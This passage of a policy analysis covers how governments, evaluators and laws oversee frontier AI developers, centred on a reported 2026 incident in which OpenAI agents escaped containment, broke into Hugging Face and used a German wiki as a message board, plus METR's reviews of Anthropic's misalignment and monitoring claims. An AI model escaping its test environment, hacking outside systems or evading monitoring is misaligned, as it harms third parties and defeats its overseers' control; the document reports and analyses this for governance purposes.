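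A diplomatic notice after the alarm of 27 June would have been much harder to justify. The staff on call saw no need even to stop the test, and readers would soon stop paying attention to a channel that carried every such alarm. A confidential report to a technical body would have suited that stage better. Other developers could then have looked for the same behaviour in their own tests, which might have been useful, since Anthropic and Meta both disclosed in the following weeks that their models had broken into real systems during testing.

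### Which channels existed in July

Governments had not set up a channel with each other for an accident of this kind. Washington and Beijing announced one two months later. The UN had a directory of national cyber contacts, but an American official could have used it only after learning the facts. *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026) reports that the White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July. That same day, The National (2026) could not establish whether anyone had notified the federal agencies responsible for cybersecurity. The FBI declined to tell the newspaper whether OpenAI had contacted the bureau.

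American reporting laws were of limited help. California requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to its emergency services office within 15 days. An official from that office told a hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. LawAI, a research institute, thought it far from clear whether the break-in triggered the reporting laws of California, New York or Illinois. If an attack by hundreds of agents on another company falls below the threshold, a government that relies on such a law for warnings will miss incidents that other governments would want to know about.

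The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But the duty begins only when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI's research prototype, which did most of the damage, was never intended for release. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes this gap. System cards would have left much the same gap, since developers write them mainly for models they release.

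European officials heard about the break-in early anyway. One told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the European Commission of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public", according to Euronext. An American company had warned a foreign authority directly, but it was not publicly known whether it had also warned its own government. Most proposals assume that a company informs its home state, which then informs other states. Direct warnings are faster, which matters when an incident may spread within minutes, but a government receiving one in a crisis might still want Washington to confirm it.

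The German case in The Next Web's report crossed a border more clearly. OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI filed an incident report with the EU, but outside researchers had found the problem before either the company or the AI Office did. OpenAI said the industry had no established standard for disclosing such behaviour and that it was working with dozens of regulators around the world, according to PYMNTS, which cited Reuters. The definition of an incident, which the workshop had left open in 2023, was still unsettled three years later.

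Frank disclosure also had a price for OpenAI, because investigations and lawsuits followed.

### Telling one government: the cryptography findings

By early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that secures messages, payments and software updates. The *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

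The disclosure gave the US government information it needed to protect its own systems, but it probably increased uncertainty for other governments. The NSA defends American networks and also intercepts foreign communications, and an unpublished weakness could help with both. Other governments cannot tell from outside which use the agency intends, and even a sincere American promise not to exploit the findings would be very hard to verify.

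Restricting the findings also creates a practical problem for governments that are replacing their cryptography. At UN cyber talks in July, several states asked for plans to move to methods that can withstand quantum computers, and Malaysia described one it was preparing for its critical infrastructure, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. (ICTs are information and communication technologies.) Without access to the findings, Malaysian officials cannot check for themselves whether the weaknesses affect the methods they plan to adopt.

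There are good reasons to tell very few people at first. Criminals could use a published attack before anyone had replaced the vulnerable software, and a secret shared with 190 governments would not last long. But these risks only justify delaying wider disclosure. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who favours careful disclosure, argued that month against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, a foreign government may find the same weakness and wonder how long the US government has known.

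The companies could give other states something to check without revealing an attack. They could set a publication date and name widely used methods that they believe are unaffected. They could also publish a digital fingerprint of each written finding, a short code computed from the document that does not reveal its contents. When the document came out, anyone could recompute the code and confirm that nobody had changed the text. That would show what the companies had written down by a certain date, though not what the NSA had done with it. Under the Helsinki arrangements, by comparison, every participating state received the notices.

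### Talks between governments

Talks between the United States and China in 2024 led to an agreement to emphasise human control over nuclear command systems, according to Romansky. In autumn 2026 the two governments went further, with promises on an incident channel and on human involvement in major military operations. Neither has announced a role for AI developers, although the incident channel depends on those companies. Each government could at least name a duty officer at every frontier developer in its country and send test messages to see how quickly somebody replies.

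The UN's informal exchanges on military AI, held in Geneva in June 2026 following General Assembly resolution 80/58, were more open to companies. Their multistakeholder format made room for participants other than governments. In its briefing for the meeting, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked states to stop using AI as a basis for targeting decisions until they had safeguards in place. It also asked them to acknowledge that the way companies license and supply these systems makes it harder to hold anyone accountable for violations.

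Human Rights Watch observed that suppliers repeat and amplify governments' claims that they must adopt military AI urgently. That is a reason to treat companies at such meetings as interested parties, but hardly to exclude them, because a supplier may be the only participant who can explain how a targeting system behaves when its data are poor. The organisers of the Montreux process had a similar problem, and they consulted security companies but did not let them join the resulting document.

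Governments have kept decisions about autonomous weapons to themselves. On 21 November 2026, after five days of talks, 128 states agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Nearly 100 countries had supported negotiations on a binding ban on weapons that can kill without a human giving the final order, but the United States, Russia and others opposed such negotiations. As in the talks on security companies, the word "instrument" leaves open whether the text will be binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down.

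Such an instrument will affect developers only through national laws and military contracts. Its subject is also narrow. Shoker and colleagues noted in 2023 that the UN's talks on conventional weapons cover only what the forum classes as weapons, which leaves out many uses of general-purpose models. A text on autonomous weapons would almost certainly not cover the agents that broke into Hugging Face, although a similar attack on a military network could start a crisis.

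### Who may speak in the UN's cyber talks

The UN's cyber process is further along than its work on AI. The Global Mechanism, a standing forum on cyber issues, held its first full meeting in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. It uses a directory in which governments have listed diplomatic and technical contacts since May 2024. An official who sees an intrusion from another country's IP addresses can look up the right counterpart and ask about it. But only governments nominate contacts, so that counterpart would still have to find the right engineer at the company involved.

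Companies, universities and civil society groups can apply for accreditation, but any government may object. Objections affected several applicants before the July meeting, where Canada, Norway, Italy and the Royal Institute of International Affairs, a British think tank, were among those who raised the matter. Some states argued that the objections deprived the talks of expertise. According to UNIDIR, others replied that the agreed rules allow objections and that these help keep the discussions from becoming politicised. In ICoCA, however, companies elect a third of the board, and no single government can keep a company out.

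Letting states veto companies' participation is understandable in talks about state behaviour, especially when a company works closely with a rival's armed forces. A veto would do much more damage in an incident network, where an objection could exclude the only people who know what happened. Governments could list a developer in the network's contact directory without admitting it to debates on international law.

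The Global Mechanism's chair has also planned a pool of experts for its thematic groups, which may give companies' specialists another way to contribute. One of these groups deals with new threats to critical infrastructure. In the main meeting, outside organisations have their own session, the stakeholder dialogue. OpenAI published its statement about Hugging Face on 21 July, while delegates were discussing cyber threats and voluntary rules for states. An accredited company could have explained such an incident to them in the stakeholder dialogue the next day, but could only have listened on 23 July, when governments discussed the contact directory.

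## From 2023: safety promises by AI developers and how they are checked

Governments have given AI developers only a marginal role in the UN's cyber talks, but since 2023 they have asked the same companies for safety promises. The first came on 21 July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight commitments at the White House. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024, bringing the total to 16 companies, none of them Chinese.

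The companies promised to have employees and outsiders test their models for dangerous abilities, to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model. The companies also promised to make it easier for outsiders to report flaws, to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, and to publish each important model's abilities and limits. The last two promises were to research harms such as bias and to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

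Several of these promises covered only models more powerful than the best of mid-2023. The text set no deadline or penalty, and the companies meant it to last until regulation covered the same issues. American consumer law can treat a broken public promise as deception, but only if a regulator chooses to bring a case and the promise is clear enough to tell whether it was broken, which is hard with a promise to prioritise research.

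### Hiroshima, Seoul, New Delhi and Washington

The G7 governments published a code of conduct for AI developers on 30 October 2023 under their Hiroshima process. Its eleven actions overlap heavily with the White House list but also include monitoring for misuse after release and reporting incidents. Companies do not sign the code. Since February 2025 they have been able to answer a questionnaire about how they apply it from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD publishes the answers but does not verify them. The first answers were due on 15 April 2025. The only consequence for a company that does not answer is that it is not listed on the website.

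The most demanding of these promises on paper are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Each company agreed to assess the risks of its models, define thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain what it would do if a model came near one. It would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below the threshold. Each company was to publish a safety framework setting this out before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The companies also agreed to be open about how they carried out these commitments, except where openness would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.

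Each company sets its own thresholds, so if two developers find the same ability in their models, one may have to stop while the other carries on, without either breaking its promises. The security companies' Code, by contrast, holds every member to the same rule on when a guard may shoot.

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, large American developers and Indian companies such as Sarvam AI voluntarily promised to publish findings from anonymous data on how people use AI, to help governments understand its effects on jobs and skills. They also promised to improve the testing of models in more languages and cultures. Both promises could be useful, but neither deals with the severe risks that companies at the Seoul summit had promised to manage.

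Safety returned to the agenda after the break-in at Hugging Face. On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

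- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says the accord formalised self-regulation as Washington's response to a series of safety failures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it more as a finished job. The accord says that laws may eventually make sense, which is compatible with both views.

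The accord still improves on Seoul in calling for an outside auditor. The Seoul companies had only to explain how outsiders were involved in their safety work, if at all. Unlike most of the earlier promises, the accord also contains a rule about conduct, which is that companies should ensure their models do not hack or get into technical systems in unintended ways. Hugging Face could tell from its own servers that somebody had done this, but it could not have told whether OpenAI's internal thresholds were sensible.

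### Who signed, and who changed the terms

Four more companies joined the Seoul commitments after the summit, bringing the total to 20. Zhipu (now called Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI are the only Chinese companies among them. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which make some of China's strongest models, did not join, but both signed a separate set of commitments that a Chinese industry alliance arranged for 17 companies in December 2024. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, compared the two texts in January 2025 and found that they had a good deal in common, including promises to test models for dangers. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's absence from the Seoul commitments therefore has more to do with which governments they want to make promises to than with what they are prepared to promise.

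The first round of the OECD's questionnaire drew 20 answers, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, as well as Japanese telephone companies and small consultancies. No leading Chinese developer replied, nor did Meta, which had joined both the White House and Seoul promises. Six companies signed the 2026 accord, but Amazon and Microsoft, two of the original seven from 2023, did not.

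By December 2025, METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies, all of them Seoul signatories. None of the three Chinese signatories was on its list. xAI had published only a draft by the Paris summit, missed its own May 2025 target for a final version, and produced one that August. A company that did nothing remained on the British government's list of signatories alongside those that met the deadline.

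There was also no way to settle an accusation, because the Seoul text gives nobody the job of deciding whether a developer has broken its promises. Google made its model Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 and published a description of its safety testing about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians wrote that this broke the Seoul promise to be transparent. Google answered that it was keeping its commitments. Part of the dispute was about whether the promise covers an "experimental" release.

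Companies have also rewritten their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. Anthropic went further in the third version of its scaling policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter essay, reports a complaint by the campaigner Nathan Calvin that this version "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He listed sacrifices the company had made for safety in the past year, such as delaying a model called Mythos, and argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry only if it stays at the frontier.

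Amodei may well be right about the downsides, and a company that stopped alone might hand the lead to a less careful one. But the change is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic signed at Seoul, which committed it, as a last resort, not to develop or release a model, whatever competitors did. Anthropic changed its policy by itself, which a security company cannot do with the Code, and a foreign government that had relied on the Seoul promise would have had no one to complain to.

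### What the scorecards measure

Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani made the first detailed study of whether companies had kept the White House commitments. Their 2025 paper, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, used a rubric based on the eight commitments to score all 16 companies on their public disclosures. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

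A company that guards its model weights well but publishes nothing about it scores zero, the same as one that leaves them on an open server. The study measured whether outsiders could see that companies were keeping their promises, and it is strong evidence on that question. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies disclose how they meet each commitment in a form that others can verify.

Two broader scorecards from December 2025 gave similar results. The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, had a panel of experts grade eight developers on safety. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek a D, and Alibaba a D−. None scored above a D for its plans to control AI much more capable than today's. The institute campaigns against building such systems, so it is not a neutral examiner, but its ranking is close to what the companies'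 published documents would suggest.

The other scorecard was the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile from 100 yes-or-no questions about what a company discloses. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, probably in part because the questions were harder and the set of companies was different. The range is more informative than the average, with IBM scoring 95 and xAI scoring 14.

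None of these studies could establish how often a company's models had misbehaved. OpenAI had the highest score for keeping its White House commitments, at 83%, and a year later its agents broke into Hugging Face. One incident does not refute the score, just as one shooting does not prove that a guard was badly trained. But the score measured how well OpenAI had kept its commitments, so it was a mistake to read it as a safety rating.

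### Who checks, and who pays

Government institutes test some models before release. Britain set up the first in November 2023, and the American institute made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Their staff give a model biology questions and hacking tasks and try to bypass its safeguards. When the two institutes tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that autumn, they could routinely bypass its safeguards, as testers could with other models at the time. Anthropic was free to release it anyway. Taxpayers fund these tests, which removes the usual worry that an auditor will be lenient to keep a client. But the institutes needed the developers' consent for access, and results for one version are weak evidence about the next.

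Certification of AI developers is closer to the system for private security companies. In December 2023 ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard for organisations that make or use AI. Amazon's cloud business obtained a certificate in November 2024 and Anthropic in January 2025. Like the security standards, ISO/IEC 42001 concerns procedures, and the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

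The scope of a certificate matters here, as it did for SGA's guards in East Africa. Amazon's first certificate covered four named services, including one that turns speech into text, so it was not a judgment on everything Amazon does with AI. As with the security standards, the certification body can withdraw the certificate if the management system seriously fails, which makes it one of the few results in this field that a developer can lose. But a company would not automatically lose its certificate if an agent escaped. Mascellino notes that Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems from test environments, and an auditor might treat prompt reporting of this kind as proof that the procedures work.

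Auditing frontier developers is also becoming a distinct occupation. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute in January 2026. The institute works out what an audit should contain but does not audit companies itself. It has proposed four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors spend a limited time on a system and rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the highest, which no developer has come near, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Rival governments would need that level of assurance to base a treaty on an audit.

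Anthropic announced the most ambitious arrangement so far on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company gave a team from METR access similar to an employee's. It also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, and at the time was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. According to Anthropic, evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but since 2025 it has run a business group that helps clients use Claude, and a damaging report would be bad for that group's sales.

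| Check | Who pays | What the outsider sees | What the result covers | Can the developer lose it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute's test | Taxpayers | The model, often before release | Certain abilities and safeguards of one version | There is nothing to lose except a good report |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The developer | Policies, records and staff | Named products or activities | Yes, if the management system seriously fails |
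| METR's October 2026 review | METR's donors | Anthropic's internal risk report | One section of that report | It gives no pass or fail |
| METR's staff inside Anthropic | METR's donors | Internal tools and non-public data | Risks that METR assesses and reports on | Anthropic could end the access |

METR is funded by donations and has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. This arrangement creates fewer financial conflicts of interest than security certification does, but an evaluator can also depend on a company in other ways. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, cites METR's admission that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In financial auditing, an accountant who had lived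 with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison is weak on this point because a bank cannot remove its supervisors. However, METR's published reviews are better evidence of whether it is willing to criticise than its staff's friendships are.

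### METR's October review of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models pose a low risk of catastrophe. One section covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, for instance by quietly sabotaging research. It argues that the models are unlikely to be very capable of acting in secret, and that the faults Anthropic knows about would do little harm. It considers severe unknown faults unlikely, given the company's experience with earlier models, its training methods and its tests. It adds that if a model did misbehave, monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage. Anthropic concedes that its models might be better at acting covertly than it believes, and might notice more often that they are being tested.

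METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined that argument on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They had started before the new arrangement for embedded evaluators and did not have that access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. After hearing the company's comments, METR made minor wording changes and clarifications that did not alter its conclusions.

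Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026. But they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They described the company's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

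This result is much less reassuring than the phrase "METR agreed" suggests. Limited ability will stop being a valid reason, since each new model is more capable than the last. If the methods might miss a higher risk, a report that reaches the same conclusion next year will be weaker evidence than the first, even if it is written in good faith.

The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. Even a careful reader of the public report would have overrated the monitoring and had no way to correct the mistake. As an outside reviewer, METR could at least tell the public that the missing evidence suggested weaker monitoring.

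The review also had clear limits. The reviewers did not see the monitoring at work, and a company that writes the report also chooses what goes into it. The review covered only one of the three kinds of risk in the document. It also carried no consequence, because METR had no certificate to withhold. An auditor who found a security company's evidence "far from adequate" ought to withhold its certificate, even if he privately thought the company's guards were harmless.

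In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February report on the risk that a model called Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development by itself. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of people who used the model. METR objected that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone.

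METR has twice accepted Anthropic's conclusion while finding the company's proof inadequate. The charitable reading is that the company's researchers know more than they manage to write down. But other governments have only the written case, and they have little reason to trust a conclusion that an evaluator can support only with outside evidence.

### More access, more redactions

Under a new arrangement, Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, desks and access to internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic gave up its veto over their conclusions. The company can still require them to remove certain sensitive information, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

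METR published two more documents on 5 November, both from a study with much better access than the October review. In one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic had written that threshold itself and had updated it in the same August report. A threshold works only if somebody can say with authority that a model has crossed it, and METR, the outside evaluator, could say only that this was plausible.

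The second document was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose the cuts and say whether they mattered, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

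METR saw more in November than in October, but the public could check less of it. Some of this is unavoidable. A company will not show an outsider its training secrets if they will soon be published, and secrets that speed up rivals may be dangerous as well as valuable. But outsiders must then judge whether METR is trustworthy, rather than whether Anthropic is. The Chinese government, for example, would have to take the word of a small American nonprofit whose staff know the company's employees socially. A second evaluator from another country with the same access would help more than a longer report from METR.

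Anthropic is also unusual in going this far. METR's previous cross-company study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), was a pilot on the risk of AI agents going rogue inside the laboratories that built them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but xAI and Chinese developers did not.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators learn much of what they know from a developer's own staff. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and at least one of them linked the dismissals to METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR had published a detailed report in late August.

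Korbak wrote on X that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he was given no further details. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models open to monitoring. According to a letter from the three, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

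ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both the researchers' account and the one OpenAI gave on 9 October. The company said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what the information was or who had received it.

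Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak's job may have included talking to METR, and he may still have told it something that OpenAI's rules did not allow. A company whose agents have just broken into another firm has good reasons to control who describes its weaknesses. But OpenAI has published nothing that would let an outsider decide, and METR could not settle the matter alone because it does not know what OpenAI's rules were.

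Whoever is right, other employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will now say less. The three wrote that they feared communications about their dismissal had already discouraged open disagreement on safety, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside monitors into the company. OpenAI had signed the accord, with its external auditors, ten days before its statement. The company and the evaluator could have avoided most of this dispute by agreeing in writing, before the work started, what staff may tell the evaluator.

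### Where a complaint would go

The three researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's own safety oversight groups. None of OpenAI's promises gave them an outside body to write to. ICoCA, by contrast, can ask a member company how it treated a whistleblower.

People outside the company are no better off. For example, the operators of the German wiki that OpenAI's agents turned into a message board might believe that OpenAI broke its Seoul promise to manage the risks of its models. The British and South Korean governments hosted the summit where OpenAI made that promise, but neither undertook to hear complaints. The OECD would publish OpenAI's next questionnaire without correcting it. Under the Washington accord, a committee of OpenAI's directors would hear from the company's auditors but would have no stated duty to hear from the wiki's operators. The operators could go to court or to a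 regulator, since [some laws now turn parts of these promises into duties], but the promises themselves give them no recourse. ICoCA's complaints process, despite its weaknesses, would at least require someone to read their complaint.

The industry has a membership body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its members exchange research and information about threats. Only companies belong to it, and it does not rule on complaints from the public about a member. The accord's signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which might lead to a firmer arrangement. For now, no government or civil society group has a vote in the Forum or in those meetings.

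ICoCA can end a security company's membership, which matters if the company needs its certificate to bid for a contract. The AI safety promises made at the White House and in Seoul have no membership, so they work more like the security industry's list of signatories before ICoCA existed, when a company only had to sign.

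## 2025–2026: governments as regulators and customers of AI developers

In the European Union, a developer that signs a voluntary code can use it to show that it is complying with the AI Act. The Act requires every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping with a chemical attack or escaping human control, its provider must also assess and reduce those risks. A model is presumed to be capable of such harm if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

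The Act gives little detail on these duties, so thirteen independent experts wrote a code of practice to supply it. More than 1,400 people from industry, universities, civil society and governments took part, and the code came out on 10 July 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes it as guidance that adds no obligations to those in the Act. But the code is more exact than the Act about when to report incidents, giving companies two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

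### What a signature earns in Europe

A company that signs the code can use it to show compliance with the Act, and the Commission then focuses on whether the company follows it. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance by other means, such as comparing its own measures with the code's one by one. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Even for signatories, following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the code's text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

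The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 signatories in April 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Meta had refused to sign in July 2025, and no big Chinese developer was on the list.

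Meta gained much less by staying out of the EU's code of practice than it would have by staying out of the Seoul commitments, or than a security company gains by staying out of ICoCA. A security company outside ICoCA avoids its questions, but Meta must still obey the EU AI Act if it offers models in Europe, and may get more questions than its rivals. Signatories can leave the EU code at any time, but the Act would still apply to them. The number of signatories therefore matters less for the EU code than it did for the security companies' Code.

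### The AI Office's first four months

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models to test them, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A developer with €20 billion in sales could be fined up to €600 million. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

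The office is small for this job. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is still more than three times ICoCA's whole workforce, and the office oversees far fewer companies and can compel them to answer.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes two confidential online tools for complaints, one for the public and one for whistleblowers. The operators of the German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over could try the public tool, although it covers only certain AI systems and will not get them compensation. A European employee in the position of OpenAI's three dismissed researchers could use the whistleblower tool to report concerns outside the company.

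On 24 August the office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.) Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such developers, had found the office very cooperative until then. In October the Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

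Bloomberg reported that by early December the European Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Any such case will have to deal with the Act's exemption for research. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from the European policy think tank cep, points out that the Act expressly excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Lawyers had already questioned that reading in October. The text supports them on unreleased prototypes, but the Commission's case would be stronger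 for any model involved that was already on sale in Europe.

Even with its new powers, the office depends on what companies tell it. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, according to the Chinese business report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The EU official who spoke to reporters said instead that the companies had informed the Commission before they went public, but in both accounts the EU heard the news from a company. In a November open letter to EU leaders, three advocacy groups and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers declare, for instance about their test results. Their reason, Uuk notes, was that the most demanding duties rest on these declarations.

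### California and New York

California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state statute specifically on frontier AI safety. The law's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

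Such a company must publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which makes the document that companies promised at Seoul enforceable in court. The company still writes the framework itself and may loosen it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's rewriting of its scaling policy, for example, would be lawful if Anthropic explained it in time.

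The law protects employees who report serious dangers. It also covers developers' internal use of their own models, which the EU's Act may not. Developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

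The duty to report incidents is much narrower. A loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" if it kills or injures someone. Deception by a model counts only if the model deceived its developer to evade its controls, did so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and thereby showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the agents were being tested for hacking, which partly explains why a state official judged the break-in to be below the threshold.

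New York's RAISE Act was signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the state cannot enforce it yet.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for incident reports | "Without undue delay" (the code sets days) | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
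| Highest penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The bill that the California Legislature passed exempts incident reports and risk summaries from the state's public records law. The case for this secrecy is the same as for ICoCA's confidential self-assessments. California may share incident reports with the federal government, but the statute does not mention foreign governments. If an AI agent escaped from a laboratory in San Francisco into a Chinese network, the state might hold the best account of what happened and have no procedure for sending it to the Chinese government.

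### California's case against OpenAI

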